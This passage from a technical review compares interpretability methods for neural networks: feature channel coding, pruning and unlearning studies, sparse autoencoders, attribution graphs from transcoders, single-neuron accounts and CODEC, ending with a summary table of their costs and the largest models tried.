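The resulting network used sparse codes. Each input had large positive weights to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron was part of the codes for 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the codes mattered, the researchers moved the activations produced by one input to the neurons in a second input's code. The strongest output was then always the one for the second input. This is better evidence than a pattern in the weights alone, because it shows that the rest of the network uses the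 code.

However, the task does not require combining inputs. It shows that training can produce overlapping codes, which is one part of feature channel coding, but not that a network sends two inputs to the same neurons to compute their AND.

The exact choice of neurons hardly mattered. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from their own codes, using only three adjustable numbers to set all the weights. The best of these had a loss 12% higher than the trained network's. When they used random codes rearranged to reduce overlaps, the loss was 36% higher. For comparison, computing half the functions perfectly gave 28 times the trained network's loss.

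Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks and found a similar effect of the loss function. They measured how much features interfere under the best linear readout, compared with the theoretical minimum for that number of features and neurons. Interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum with squared error, but almost exactly at the minimum with fourth-power error. Random codes also came within 0.05% of the minimum, so low interference doesn't show that training has found a special arrangement.

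Shi and colleagues count Adler and colleagues' networks among the trained examples of computation with shared neurons. They consider it an open question which tasks and training methods lead to such solutions.

### Using the codes to study pruning and unlearning

Bebchuk and Shavit use the codes to study "lottery tickets", which are small parts of a network that can be trained alone to nearly the accuracy of the whole. To find one, they trained a network, kept the largest 25% of its hidden-layer weights, reset these to their initial values and trained again. In their main example, the full network was 97.8% accurate and the retrained small network 96.3%, but their codes differed, with many clauses assigned to different neurons. Before retraining, the small network was already 85.6% accurate, and removing the other 75% of the weights had by itself produced many of the expected sign patterns.

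The codes in one trained network may therefore be only one of many solutions to the same task. The formula and the kinds of patterns that represent its clauses stay the same across solutions.

Kodama and colleagues used the framework to test whether erasure methods actually remove knowledge from networks. They trained networks on formulas, then tried to erase one clause by three methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to get the clause wrong. The task vector method trains the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original weights. Distillation trains another network to imitate the original on data without the clause.

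The researchers tuned the methods so that the network no longer recognised the clause but still recognised the others. They then measured how far the weights for the clause had moved, using cosine distance, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. They also counted how many epochs (passes through the training data) of further training brought the clause back, stopping after 60.

| Method | Distance (positive neurons, negative neurons) | Epochs with examples of the clause | Epochs with examples of other clauses |
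|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000, 0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 0.004, 0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) |
| Distillation | 1.013, 0.989 | 17 | all failed |

The first two methods left the code almost intact, and training on other clauses often restored the erased clause. Testing only the network's answers would not have revealed this.

The large distance after distillation is harder to interpret because a distilled network learns its own codes, so its weights could be unrelated to the original ones even if it still computed the clause. The relearning results are better evidence that distillation removed the clause, since the distilled networks failed to recover it within 60 epochs even when trained on the full data, which included it. Searching the distilled network for any set of neurons that the clause's inputs share would be a more direct test than comparing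 its weights with the original's.

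## How these explanations compare with sparse autoencoders, circuits and single-neuron accounts

Most researchers who try to explain large language models use a second network to extract features, trace circuits made of those features, or study neurons one at a time. Fewer look for codes in the weights or interactions in the outputs. The more common approaches are alternatives to these combination-based ones, but they also need a way to combine their parts.

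### Learned features as the unit

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to compress and rebuild the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Its decoder then rebuilds x, apart from a constant, as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a fixed pattern of values across the layer, called a direction, and zⱼ is the strength of that pattern in the current input. Researchers look at the inputs that make zⱼ large and use them to name the feature, for example "legal terminology". The aim is to undo superposition. If one number stored two features as f₁ − f₂, their directions would be 1 and −1.

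A learned feature is therefore already a combination of neurons, but the formula only adds features up, with no term for the joint effect of two features.

The features that sparse autoencoders find may also not be the network's own. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK, which fixes the number of active features per input, recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. These percentages may not apply to real networks, whose features may not point in random directions as the artificial ones did. Still, the experiment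 shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately from the wrong features.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models, holding some of the weights at or near their random starting values. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model from 2024, these versions scored almost as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. One version was only partly random, because each direction could change as long as its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at or above 0.8. This allows a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that good functional performance doesn't guarantee reproducible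 features.

### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder learns to imitate the computation: it takes the input of a block of neurons and predicts the block's output, using sparse features in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders whose features read from one layer and can write to all later ones. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain an output, they follow these steps:

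1. Replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features.
2. Correct the transcoder's errors for this prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the replacement gives exactly the original output.
3. Draw an attribution graph, with arrows between features. The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activation times the weight that connects it to the second.
4. Remove the features and arrows with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained.
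5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The model had to abbreviate the made-up name "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph shows three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to "DAG".

The method relies heavily on the corrections in step 2. Without them, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the model only 50% of the time, in a test that left out words the model found easy. The checks in step 5 mostly agreed with the graphs. However, the graphs don't explain why attention moved information from one word to another, and they are hard to read because a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations have since replicated and extended the method.

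### An AND and an OR with the same graph

The arrows into a feature add up, so a graph for one prompt can hide a joint effect. Transcoder features have a threshold. A feature's activation equals its total input if that is above the threshold, and zero otherwise. Suppose two features both receive 1 from "never" and 1 from "fails", but have different thresholds:

| Words present | Total input | Activation with threshold 1.5 | Activation with threshold 0.5 |
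|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "fails" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the feature activates only when both words are present, and their interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. With a threshold of 0.5, either word alone activates it, and the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For a prompt with both words, the two thresholds give the same graph, with two arrows of strength 1 leading to an activation of 2.

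Adler and colleagues make a general criticism of circuits from autoencoders and transcoders. They write that these circuits show which features influence which others on a particular input, but not how the features depend on one another across all inputs, what function produces that dependence, or how the network computes it.

The complaint is correct for a single graph, but researchers can partly answer it. They can look up the threshold, or remove "fails" and see whether the feature turns off. The best answer comes from Ameisen and colleagues' work on "global weights", the connections between features before they are multiplied by the activations for a prompt. These weights are the same for every input. Interference makes many of them hard to interpret, but Ameisen and colleagues used them to work out how a model adds small numbers. That result describes a function and covers more than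 one prompt. It doesn't settle how the original network computes the sum, because the weights belong to the transcoder, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that the two may use different mechanisms.

Feature channel coding, by contrast, reads the logic from the network's own weights, but only in small networks. Adler and colleagues describe autoencoders and transcoders as approximations of the decoding step that deeper networks would require, so these tools could be combined with feature channel coding.

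Other combination-based methods involve a similar trade-off. SPEX can distinguish the AND from the OR by masking words, without examining the model's internals, but it doesn't show where in the model two words interact. Prophecy can sometimes prove an exact rule, but the neurons in its rules have no names, and the proofs stop working in large networks. With autoencoders, researchers can name millions of features in large models, but with less certainty that the names are right.

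### The return to single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence, including some that Cammarata helped find. InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

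Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting the sides separately raises the 90% figure, since a neuron with one job on each side counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata also warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored. La Rosa and colleagues, who included weak activations, judged most neurons in image classifiers to be polysemantic.

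According to Cammarata, many of the remaining mixtures developed in stages. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word through a few of its many "expert" blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, from which another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, though, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description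 repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

Sparsity differs in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed per word, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The largest model is therefore sparser but still leaves more neurons to explain.

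Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by what they add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. To read what a neuron adds, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, which estimates how a change in a middle layer affects the output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some very noisy positions corrupt this average, so individual readings may be wrong. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that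 an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. It also reports that most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Kodama and colleagues had seen the same in two of their three methods, on much smaller networks.

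*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with autoencoders. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and set all others to their average activation. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and a circuit of autoencoder features needs roughly the same number of parts. Neurons had looked worse in earlier work partly because researchers measured a block's output, after its last weights had mixed the neurons together. Circuits made from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those outputs.

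### Do clear neurons make combinations unnecessary?

Cammarata's essay weakens one argument for studying combinations. The best-known example of superposition was a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. If the network stored cars this way, some later neuron would have to read the combination, and Cammarata now says none does. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This matters for feature channel coding because the evidence for its shared codes comes only from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

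The reasons for measuring interactions largely hold even when each part has a clear meaning, because the parts can still have joint effects, as "never" and "fails" do in the film review network.

Joint effects also appear in the neuron studies. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model recalls facts through several paths. If either of two paths is enough for a correct answer (counted as 1), their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and removing one path at a time would make both look useless. Tigges and colleagues distinguish a neuron's roles by its interactions with other parts of the network. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them. For a question about the capital of the state containing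 Dallas, they found 257 neurons, picked out 23 by hand and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer.

Arora and colleagues' measures can even be rewritten as an interaction. Let M be the full model's score, C the score with only the circuit intact, R the score with only the rest intact, and N the score with neither. They define faithfulness as (C − N)/(M − N) and completeness as (R − N)/(M − N), so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. It follows that

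1 − faithfulness − completeness = (M − C − R + N)/(M − N)

The numerator is the usual four-term interaction, here between the circuit and the rest of the model. It is close to zero for a near-perfect circuit, so the circuit's 200 neurons act almost independently of the others on this task. It does not measure the interactions within the 19,900 pairs of neurons inside the circuit.

Sparsity should make combinations easier to study. In the experiment by Tigges and colleagues, 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts stayed active in each layer for each word. That leaves 51,040 pairs to check instead of 8.4 million.

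Combining directions can also have an effect very different from the sum of their separate effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Each vector worked for its own task, but adding both steered the model towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so the result shows that such effects are possible but not that they are common.

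### CODEC: groups of neurons that contribute together

CODEC falls between the two camps. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, look for groups of hidden neurons, as Prophecy does, but group them by their contributions to the output instead of their activations. In an image classifier, they treat all neurons that look for the same pattern at different positions as one channel. The method has four steps:

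1. For each image, use Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each channel contributes to the score of the predicted class.
2. Keep only the positive contributions.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these contributions. Each direction it learns, called a mode, is a set of channels that tend to contribute on the same images.
4. Remove a mode's main channels, or keep only those, and measure the network's accuracy.

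Contributions solve a problem that affected both Prophecy and the logical descriptions of neurons, which is that a neuron can be active without affecting the output. In the review network, a copy of h₂ with no connection to the output would be active whenever h₂ is, but its contribution would always be zero. Contributions also have a sign. When both words are present, h₁ has an activation of 3 but contributes −3, while h₂ has an activation of 1 and contributes 6.

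Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ResNet-50, using 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. Its modes, which are based on contributions, matched the classes better than single channels did and, in the middle layers, better than modes based on activations. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely linked to black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy for that class and hardly affected others. Across all classes, eliminating a class required removing fewer channels when they were chosen using modes based on contributions rather than activations.

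The effects were weaker in ViT-B, an image model that uses attention. In its deeper half, removing activation-based modes harmed other classes more than the target class, so the most active units there may work against the class they seem to represent.

These removals are a better causal test than most combination-based methods have. But a mode is a combination only in the sense that its channels occur together. Integrated Gradients divides the whole output among the channels, so their separate scores include the effects of any interaction but don't show that it occurred. Step 2 also discards opposing contributions such as h₁'s. One could test whether the channels in a mode interact by comparing the effect of removing them all together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

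### The methods side by side

The table lists the nine combination-based proposals, followed by the four alternatives.

| Method | Parts combined | Access needed | Cost | Causal test | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCT | states of neurons in one layer | weights, activations | thousands of solver runs per image | none for combinations | digit classifier with 316 hidden neurons |
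| Prophecy | states of neurons | activations; weights for proofs | seconds to hours per proof | proofs, but no changes to neurons | CLIP (unproved rules) |
| Compositional explanations | named concepts | activations, labelled images or text | up to about 96 minutes per neuron | edited or masked inputs | image classifiers such as DenseNet-161 |
| Fault location (BEN) | image segments | outputs | 20–25 runs per image | masked segments | VGG16 |
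| Neural Interaction Detection | input features | weights | one calculation per network | none on the network itself | small feed-forward networks |
| Integrated Hessians | pairs of input features | derivatives | usually under 300 sample points per input | none on the network itself | DistilBERT |
| Harsanyi interactions | about ten words or patches | outputs | 2ⁿ runs for n parts | masked inputs | language models with 14 billion parameters |
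| SPEX and ProxySPEX | words, sentences, attention heads | outputs; control of heads | thousands of runs or more | masked inputs, removed heads | GPT-4o mini (words), Llama-3.1-8B (heads) |
| Feature channel coding | inputs that share neurons | weights | correlations between weights | none for ANDs | small networks with one hidden layer |
| Sparse autoencoders | directions across a layer | activations | about 12 GPU-hours for one layer of Gemma-2-2B | edited features | GPT-4 |
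| Attribution graphs | transcoder features | weights, activations, derivatives | training of up to 30 million features | changed features | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Single neurons | none, or groups made afterwards | weights, activations | no second network to train | neurons switched off or strengthened | Kimi K3 (trillions of parameters) |
| CODEC | channels that contribute together | activations, derivatives | 4.1 hours for 50,000 images, plus minutes per layer | removed or kept channels | ResNet-50, ViT-B |

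Melander and colleagues also timed the first step of CODEC on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters, but did not look for modes in it.

The table can't show which method explains a model best. That would require testing an interaction method and an alternative on the same model and task. The comparisons of ProxySPEX with LASSO and of BEN with SHAP do this, but only with alternatives that score one feature at a time. Arora and colleagues compare neurons with autoencoder features, but include no interaction method. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures interactions among autoencoder features, so it combines the two approaches instead of comparing them.

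Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good model for such a test. Butler and colleagues have removed attention heads from it, and Arora and colleagues have traced its neurons, though on different tasks. One could take a neuron circuit, switch off random subsets of its neurons, and fit two formulas to the results, one with a single number per neuron and one that adds terms for pairs of neurons. If the second formula predicted the effects of switching off new subsets no better than the first, single-neuron scores would be enough for that circuit.
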